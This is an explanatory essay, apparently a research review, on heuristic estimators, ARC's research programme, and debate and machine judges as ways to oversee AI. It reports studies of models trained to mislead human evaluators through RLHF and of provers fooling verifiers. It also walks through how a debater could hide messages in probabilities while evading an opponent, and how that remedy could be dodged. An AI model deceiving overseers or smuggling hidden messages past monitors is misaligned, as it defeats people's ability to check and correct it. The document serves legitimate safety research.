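Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so that G(aX + bY) = aG(X) + bG(Y).
- The estimator respects proofs. If there is a proof that X can't be negative, someone can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at zero or above, whatever other arguments people submit.
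- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, keeps track of cumulants, which are means, covariances and similar measures of how three or more quantities vary together. It treats any cumulant it doesn't track as zero, which can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.9, as is that of Y and Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, the method sets it to zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, even though a square can't be negative. Guessing 0.81 for the missing covariance would give 0.42, which is at least possible, but nobody knew an efficient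 way to make good guesses in general.

Two years later, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The paper's example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. An unknown digit is 4.5 on average, so the estimate starts at 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs it reaches the true value, 78.

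Before any proof arrives, the estimator should also expect its estimate after the first proof to be 90. If it could foresee a rise, it should have raised its estimate already. In symbols, G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever the arguments in Π′ are among those in Π. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues call this iterated estimation. A related property, error orthogonality, requires the estimator's error to be uncorrelated with any estimate based on arguments it already has, because it could use any correlation to improve its estimate.

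Neither property has yet led to a working estimator. A program could satisfy iterated estimation just by returning its current estimate whenever it is asked about its own later one. The researchers therefore tried a more concrete version, which requires the errors to average out over a known collection of problems. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator for the expected product of normally distributed variables is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. For the permanent of a matrix, the accurate estimator sometimes returned negative values where only positive ones were possible. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

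### The no-coincidence conjecture

A judge that weighs reasons is useful only if true claims usually have reasons that someone can submit. In 2023 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed as a general principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

One example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. From how rare nth powers are among the whole numbers, Christiano, Neyman and Xu estimate a 2.8% chance of a solution for n = 4. Further arguments move this to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. For n = 3, the same method gives a probability of 1, although there is no solution. It fails because a formula turns any solution for n = 3 into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the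 estimate drops from 1 to 0.

The evidence across many conjectures is subjective. Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they also judged which arguments were convincing.

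In 2025 ARC stated a precise version for reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits in a way that one can undo. Take a circuit on 3n bits, and call an input a hit if it ends in n zeros and its output does too. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing the same, so a typical circuit has about 1,024 hits. The chance that a random circuit has none is around e^−1024. The computational no-coincidence conjecture holds that there is a polynomial-time program V, which receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

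- for every circuit without hits, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

V can be less strict than a proof checker, because it may accept some circuits that have hits. The conjecture requires completeness on every circuit without hits but soundness only on most random circuits, so a prover who designed both the circuit and the advice might still fool V.

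Refuting the conjecture would be very hard, because a refutation would also prove that P and NP are different. If P equaled NP, "no" answers to NP problems would always have short certificates, as "yes" answers do, and V could check a certificate that the circuit has no hits. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) brings the question closer to AI by using wide random neural networks as the baseline for what is typical.

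### Strict proofs about small transformers

Researchers can prove properties of a trained network if it is small enough. Gross and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for one-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest of K numbers. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers write a verifier program V(θ, E) that takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E of how the network works, and returns a lower bound on its accuracy that holds even in the worst case.

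Running the network on every input always gives a perfect bound. If the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 17 million runs, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64. An explanation saves work by replacing many runs with one calculation. Gross and colleagues found that the better they understood a network, the less computation their proofs needed. They could also grade how faithful an explanation was by how tight the bound was.

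The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was an accumulation of small errors with no structure. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each shifting an output by 0.1 in one direction or the other. A proof has to allow for a total shift of 10, in case they all point the same way, whereas independent effects would typically shift the output by about 1. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for heuristic guarantees about the typical case. That would make the bounds much tighter, but the small effects might line up in a network that training had pushed towards hiding something.

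### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested ways to estimate how often small transformers produce a particular rare output. The inputs came from eight distributions, including English and Spanish text. The table gives average error scores for two of the models; lower scores are better.

| Method | One model | Another model |
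|---|---|---|
| The same guess every time | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| Extrapolation from a normal distribution (GLD) | 5.77 | 6.12 |
| Extrapolation from two parts treated as independent (QLD) | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| Importance sampling, first version (ITGIS) | 2.22 | 3.23 |
| Importance sampling, second version (MHIS) | 3.29 | 3.16 |

The extrapolation methods run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a simple distribution to values inside it, and estimate how often those values would become extreme enough to cause the rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the output, then corrects the estimate for that search. QLD is the method closest to a heuristic argument because it assumes that two parts of the model's internal state are independent. It clearly beat a constant guess, but both kinds of importance sampling did better on average. An ARC researcher's talk, *Low probability estimation*,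 reports that methods that use a model's internals still beat naive sampling.

Later work found weaknesses in both approaches. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs and then returns an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake for an auditor. Extrapolation usually overestimates the probability, because its preprocessing step removes correlations between the parts but not every kind of dependence. The method proposed in 2026 instead breaks a rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could become nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before.

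### Estimates without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to simpler networks and a more definite goal. *Competing with sampling* explains that ARC's estimators should do at least as well as running the network on random inputs, and much better when the network has a structure they can use. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of a flag. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

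In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that every network architecture has an estimator that can match the accuracy of sampling in the same computing time, if it is given a suitable explanation for each setting of the weights. The explanation can be at most about as long as the weights. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined, but which roughly means that it never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones.

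This rule has odd consequences. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer 0.0001, because only 100 of the million outputs are known and there is no reason to expect the same from the rest. Sampling is almost certainly closer to the truth in this case. But ARC worries about a model that behaves well on every test input and badly elsewhere, and the rule makes sense against such a model because it doesn't allow a good average to be inferred from test results without a reason. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), reasons are also useful because they can show whether a circuit accepts two inputs through the same mechanism or different ones.

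By the end of 2025, ARC had estimators that competed with sampling on several random problems, such as the permanent of a matrix filled at random with 1s and −1s. The main result so far concerns neural networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate such a network's average output without running it on a single input:

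1. The inputs are random noise with a normal distribution, so their means, covariances and higher cumulants are known exactly.
2. For each layer, the program calculates from the weights approximately how these cumulants change. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes longer.
3. The means in the last layer are the estimate.

For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose neurons apply polynomial functions, and it applies only when the error is fairly small. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

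The advantage was greater for rare events. With N runs, sampling is practically useless for probabilities far below 1/N. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method, using about as much arithmetic as N runs, sometimes came within 30% of probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N. For example, with enough arithmetic for a million runs, it could sometimes estimate the chance of a one-in-100-million event.

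However, these networks were untrained. Training can create specific high-order relationships between neurons that the method would ignore, and ARC expects to need an explanation that identifies them. The researchers had also made no serious attempt to adapt the programs to the hardware, and the programs often took longer to run than sampling even when they used less arithmetic.

### When the prover chooses the arguments

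In an oversight game, the arguments come from a prover rewarded for a particular verdict. Unlike a proof checker, a heuristic estimator can return a wrong estimate even when every argument it receives is correct.

For example, a sum might have 9,000 hidden numbers, of which 3,000 are 2 and 6,000 are −1. The true total is 0, and the estimate also starts at 0 because the numbers average 0. Each argument proves the value of one number. Alice wants a high estimate, so she reveals a thousand of the 2s, which raises it to 2,000.

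An opponent reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If Bob answers each 2 with a −1, the estimate is 1,000 after a thousand turns each and 3,000 after 3,000 turns each. Alice has then run out of 2s, but the estimate returns to 0 only after Bob reveals all the remaining numbers. Alice has the advantage because each of her arguments moves the estimate twice as far as each of Bob's. Christiano, Neyman and Xu give a version with an infinite sum, in which the true value is finite but the estimate grows without limit as the debate continues. Even proven upper and lower bounds don't guarantee that an estimate converges.

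A judge could correct for this if its input included how Alice picked her arguments. If she always submits the strongest one she can find, her failure to find a stronger one is also evidence. But a heuristic estimator takes only the arguments as input, not how they were chosen.

A completeness condition would help against cherry-picking. Christiano, Neyman and Xu want an estimator G for which an honest prover has some argument π that keeps the estimate of X close to the right value μ, whatever other arguments anyone adds to the set S. In symbols, ∃π ∀S ∋ π: G(X | S) ≈ μ. The sum of 9,000 numbers has no such argument unless it reveals nearly all of them. They think that cherry-picking causes trouble only for "poorly behaved" quantities like this one. If it affected ordinary quantities too, they write, that would "call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments". It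 is unclear whether a network's failure rate is poorly behaved. The failure rate is also a sum over a huge number of inputs, and a developer could submit arguments only about those on which the network is safe.

No estimator can be complete in the full sense of eventually becoming certain of every true statement. The counterexample is a statement S that amounts to "the estimator never settles on certainty about S". If the estimator never does, S is true and the estimator fails to become certain of it. If the estimator does, S is false, and the estimator has given its true negation a probability of zero.

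Recent plans from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoid the problem of dishonest arguments by trusting whoever supplies the explanation. While one algorithm trains the network, another runs alongside it and writes the explanation, which the estimator doesn't check. ARC argues that some relevant facts have no short verification, for example that training tried a great many random networks and kept an unusually unlucky one. An estimator that checked the explanation might take longer by a factor of the network's size, or about a billion times longer for a network with a billion parameters, and ARC doubts that this would be practical. An estimator that relies on an unchecked explanation could help a developer who controls the training, but it would not be a sound judge for a regulator who receives the finished weights and an explanation from a company with an interest in the result.

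### Can the programme succeed?

*Returning to ARC*, a post by the organisation's executive director, calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet" and is enthusiastic about its chances. The ARC researcher Michael Winer is more guarded in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal view of the work. Winer writes that ARC does not completely understand how to encode a network's structure or use it in an estimate, and that there is not "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". Winer would consider continued failure on toy examples "a huge red flag".

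Cryptography gives one reason to expect difficulty. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights could hide its workings in the same way, an estimator given only the finished weights would fail. Winer says this is why ARC wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

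The gap between random and trained networks is still wide. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that designing good estimators for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models". The center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of such models, all with fewer than 1,500 parameters. The largest one the team thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, according to a summary of *AlgZoo*.

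Even a good estimator would also need a distribution of inputs and a definition of catastrophe. Winer thinks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can learn what inputs a model will meet by ordinary sampling, because nobody has optimised nature to look good to people, whereas training has optimised the model to do so, possibly by fooling them. This argument is less reassuring for inputs from users who are trying to make the model misbehave. To define catastrophe, ARC suggests a detector built from language models that investigate each output, but acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. The detector is a learned verifier, and even an exact estimate of how often it raises the alarm would miss every catastrophe that it fails to recognise.

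## Does removing the human judge remove the pressure to model and persuade people?

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid human judges because a system trained on people's approval benefits from modelling them. A machine judge removes the direct reward for doing so. But a prover trained against a machine may still produce arguments that mislead people, and a language model has learned a great deal about people before any oversight game begins.

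### Training on people's approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training models to win people's approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to predict people's ratings, then uses those predictions as the reward. The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten to judge each program. Training barely increased the share of correct outputs, but afterwards people accepted far more of the wrong ones.

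| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A model of people's verdicts on such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | A model of people's general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The first model learned to invent more plausible evidence and to defend a wrong answer consistently. The original model had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The second model wrote programs that were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

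We may learn little about ordinary training from these figures. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original results may still illustrate what a model learns when it exploits a flawed reward, but they are weak evidence of how often normal RLHF leads models to mislead people.

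### A program that checks what people check

No person or model of a person scored the programs during training. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. To imitate this, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

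The judge was therefore an exact checker, yet people ended up accepting more faulty programs. The model had no access to the evaluators' tests, but it had learned to pass simple tests, and the evaluators also used simple tests.

The researchers then rewarded only correct answers and only programs that passed every test in the benchmark, an average of 34 per problem. The share of correct outputs rose, and people's acceptance of wrong ones rose much less. The arguments for answers became generally unconvincing, so people often chose "unsure". When people judged programs, their confidence better predicted whether they were right.

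A program supplied the reward for programming in both cases, but the cases differed in how much it tested. Replacing a person with a program therefore doesn't help much if the program misses the same errors. A prover gains less from errors that people overlook when the program checks much more than a person would. The bugs that Chandna and colleagues found may affect this comparison too, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures.

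### Does persuading a machine carry over to persuading people?

The main evidence that training against a machine judge can make a model better at misleading people comes from Kirchner and colleagues. Their human contractors became worse at spotting a sneaky prover's mistakes as it learned to fool a small verifier, though fatigue may explain the decline. The researchers also had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. Over the rounds, the average rating improved, but the worst portion of each solution was still rated clearly wrong, because the prover was confining its errors to fewer places.

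GPT-4 doesn't get tired, so fatigue can't explain this change. The change suggests how the solutions could have fooled more people, though it doesn't prove that they did. Almost any reader will find a solution with one small mistake harder to reject than one full of mistakes, and a prover can learn to write solutions with only one small mistake without using any information about people.

Persuasive skill can also help people find the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but could see which quotations from it were genuine. In each turn, a debater wrote 16 arguments, and another copy of the model, which also couldn't read the story, picked the one most likely to persuade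 a judge. This optimised the arguments against a machine without further training. For comparison, the researchers tested consultancy, in which a single model argued for an assigned answer, either the right one or the wrong one.

| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Arguments chosen to persuade a machine thus helped people reach the right answer, especially when an opponent could reply. When the judge was a model, choosing among more arguments made its verdicts more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, because it helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one.

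What persuades a machine only partly predicts what persuades people. When models judged the debates, GPT-4 Turbo had an Elo rating of 141, Claude 2.1 had 79 and GPT-3.5 had −60. People also found GPT-4 Turbo the most persuasive. The ratings imply that Claude 2.1 should win about 69% of its debates against GPT-3.5, but the two did about equally well with human judges. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them. The skill also carried over imperfectly between machines, as the judge's accuracy improved less when a different model picked the arguments.

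The three debaters were different models, so the study can't separate the effect of optimising against a machine from the debaters' general ability. In the experiments that used only GPT-4 models, people's accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% whether or not a machine had picked the arguments, but the questions and prompts also changed between experiments.

Later studies have tested parts of this result without repeating the whole design. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debates helped people but not Claude Sonnet 4, which is some evidence that the two respond to different things. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The models in that study had no hidden text to quote from, which may be why a single adviser was less useful than in the study by Khan and colleagues. The models also hadn't been optimised against any judge, so the results don't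 directly show whether such optimisation carries over to people.

Without an opponent, true claims may lose much of their persuasive advantage over false ones. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations with a single persuader and found that the advantage was smaller when the persuader was a language model than when it was a human. When people were unsure of their view, the models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. The paper suggests that the advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. If so, a prover trained only against machines could still mislead a person who later hears it without an opponent.

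### Hidden messages in honest debates

A debater can also influence people without defending anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice, one of the debaters, can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge never asked about. The verdict is correct, but Alice has also shaped readers' beliefs about who is to blame.

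Even a bare answer can carry such a message. Suppose a program must find any one of four marked entries in a long list, three in one half and one in the other. If it picks among the four at random, its answer falls in the half with three 75% of the time, so a correct answer also gives some evidence of where the other entries are. A program that controls how it searches could deliberately favor one half to send a message of its own.

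Holland and colleagues analyse this mathematically for doubly-efficient debate about computations with random steps. In these debates, Bob can dispute any probability that Alice states. The analysis lets Alice bias every probability slightly, upwards if some hidden hypothesis is true and downwards if it is false.

Take a program with K = 1, meaning that small errors in the probabilities have little effect on its final answer. Bob then objects if her figure differs from his own estimate by 1/300 or more, and the proof shows that Alice can safely use any bias below 1/2,400. Suppose the true probability is 50% at every step and she uses a bias of 1/3,000:

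1. She states about 50.03% to signal "yes" and 49.97% to signal "no".
2. Over nine million steps, "yes" produces about 3,000 more 1s than an even split would. Chance alone typically shifts the number by about 1,500.
3. A reader who knows the true probabilities and checks whether more than half the bits are 1s can recover her message about 98% of the time.
4. Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the program's own chance of answering "yes", as it would if she were honest.

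A larger bias conveys the message in fewer steps but is easier to detect. The amount disclosed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the bias, until the message is complete. If Alice doubles the bias, she needs a quarter as many steps, but in this example she would be outside the safe range. The theorem also assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%. A step whose outcome is nearly fixed leaves Alice little room for a message.

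As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's figures drift in one direction over many steps, even if no single figure is far enough off to dispute. With a window of 10,000 steps, Bob can expose a steady bias of 1/15,000 or more. Alice's chance of winning with such a bias is at most 1 in 150, while an honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. But the judge has to check her figures at all 10,000 steps in the window instead of only one.

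Alice could still use a smaller bias, but then she would need more than 225 million steps to send the same message as reliably. She could also push the odd-numbered steps up and the even-numbered ones down, so that the average drift stays near zero while a reader who knows the pattern can still decode the message. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy limits one way of disclosing information and doesn't make the transcript confidential.

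If a program judges the debate and nobody reads the transcript, a message hidden in it can't influence a person. But developers may keep transcripts for audits or reuse them as training data, and then people or other AI systems read them. People also usually want to use the answer, such as a design or a program, even if they never look at the debate. If several answers would pass the judge's check, the prover can choose among them by criteria the judge doesn't check.

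The theory assumes a debater with a hidden aim and doesn't show that training would produce one. If the judge rewards only the verdict, Alice has no reason to send messages, and no reason to stop unless they reduce her chance of winning.

### What pretraining already provides

People write to explain, please and persuade, so a model that learns to predict their writing learns a lot about how readers react. For example, representing what someone would resent or accept helps the model predict their reply to an angry letter. A language model therefore has models of people before any judge scores it.

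A model can adapt to a particular audience without training on that audience. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) asked language models which of two positions they would defend to convince a judge. The models were much more likely to abandon their usual position when the prompt described a judge with the opposite view.

Current models are also very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition, argued for policy positions they had spent about eight hours preparing. They shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This shows that a prover could enter an oversight game already able to persuade people, though the comparison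 doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

Changing the judge changes which of these abilities earn further reward. A proof checker doesn't reward flattery or a confident tone, so training against it creates no pressure to improve them, or to remove them unless they get in the way of finding proofs. Training may make a model's reasoning unreadable to people, as it did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but the model may still know how people think.

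The machine judge therefore addresses only part of Kumar and Garrabrant's concern. A later human audit of the system's work is more independent, because training didn't select the work for passing such an audit. But the system may still have learned enough from human text to manipulate the auditors. To avoid this, developers would have to train the system without human text, as with AlphaGo Zero, and this works only for tasks where a system with random weights can earn some reward.

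### The price of keeping people out

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in reply to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay that avoiding human models would sacrifice too much usefulness. A useful system needs a lot of information about what people want, and a system with that much information can model people, even if only implicitly and without being designed to. Shah doubted that developers would accept less useful systems unless they coordinated or one of them had a large lead.

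By the time Garrabrant and Shah discussed the question in 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was that they make a system harder to oversee. Overseers might learn to tell from a system's internals whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but Garrabrant thought it would be far harder to tell whether a system thinking about people is trying to help or manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would give overseers a clearer rule to enforce.

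Shah replied that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, not on who gives the feedback. Amplification with human overseers could produce a physics system that models people very little, while a marketing system has to model them extensively whoever judges it. But Shah came to accept that feedback on how a system reasons gives it much more information about people than feedback on results alone. For physics, Shah guessed it might be ten times as much, but admitted making up the number.

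Using a machine judge that scores only results avoids giving the system this information about people, but it also removes human oversight of the reasoning. The system then develops its ways of reasoning through trial and error, and these may be alien to people and hard to check. Garrabrant granted that this could be the larger danger. Shah thought that a system trained only for science might be safer when somewhat more capable than people, but more dangerous when far more capable. At that level, if it wanted more resources, it could quickly learn about people and start to deceive them.

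Garrabrant and Shah agreed that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk but disagreed about what to do. Garrabrant wanted researchers to pursue both, partly because so few people were working on systems without human models. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

Proof checkers partly avoid this dilemma because the rules they use to check every step contain almost no information about people. But they check only the finished proof, not the thinking that produced it. Lean would accept a valid proof even if the prover had considered how to influence its users while working on it.

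Garrabrant's clear line is also harder to draw for systems built on language models. These systems already have models of people, so overseers would need to detect when a system is using them, and for what. Wen and colleagues tried a related kind of detection with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used such a probe to detect, almost perfectly, when a model was writing flawed programs that it had been deliberately trained to write. In Wen and colleagues' study, the probe did little better than chance on the programs that had misled people. This result may support Garrabrant's pessimism about oversight, but a simpler explanation is that the model did not represent its programs as wrong, so the probe had no deception to find.
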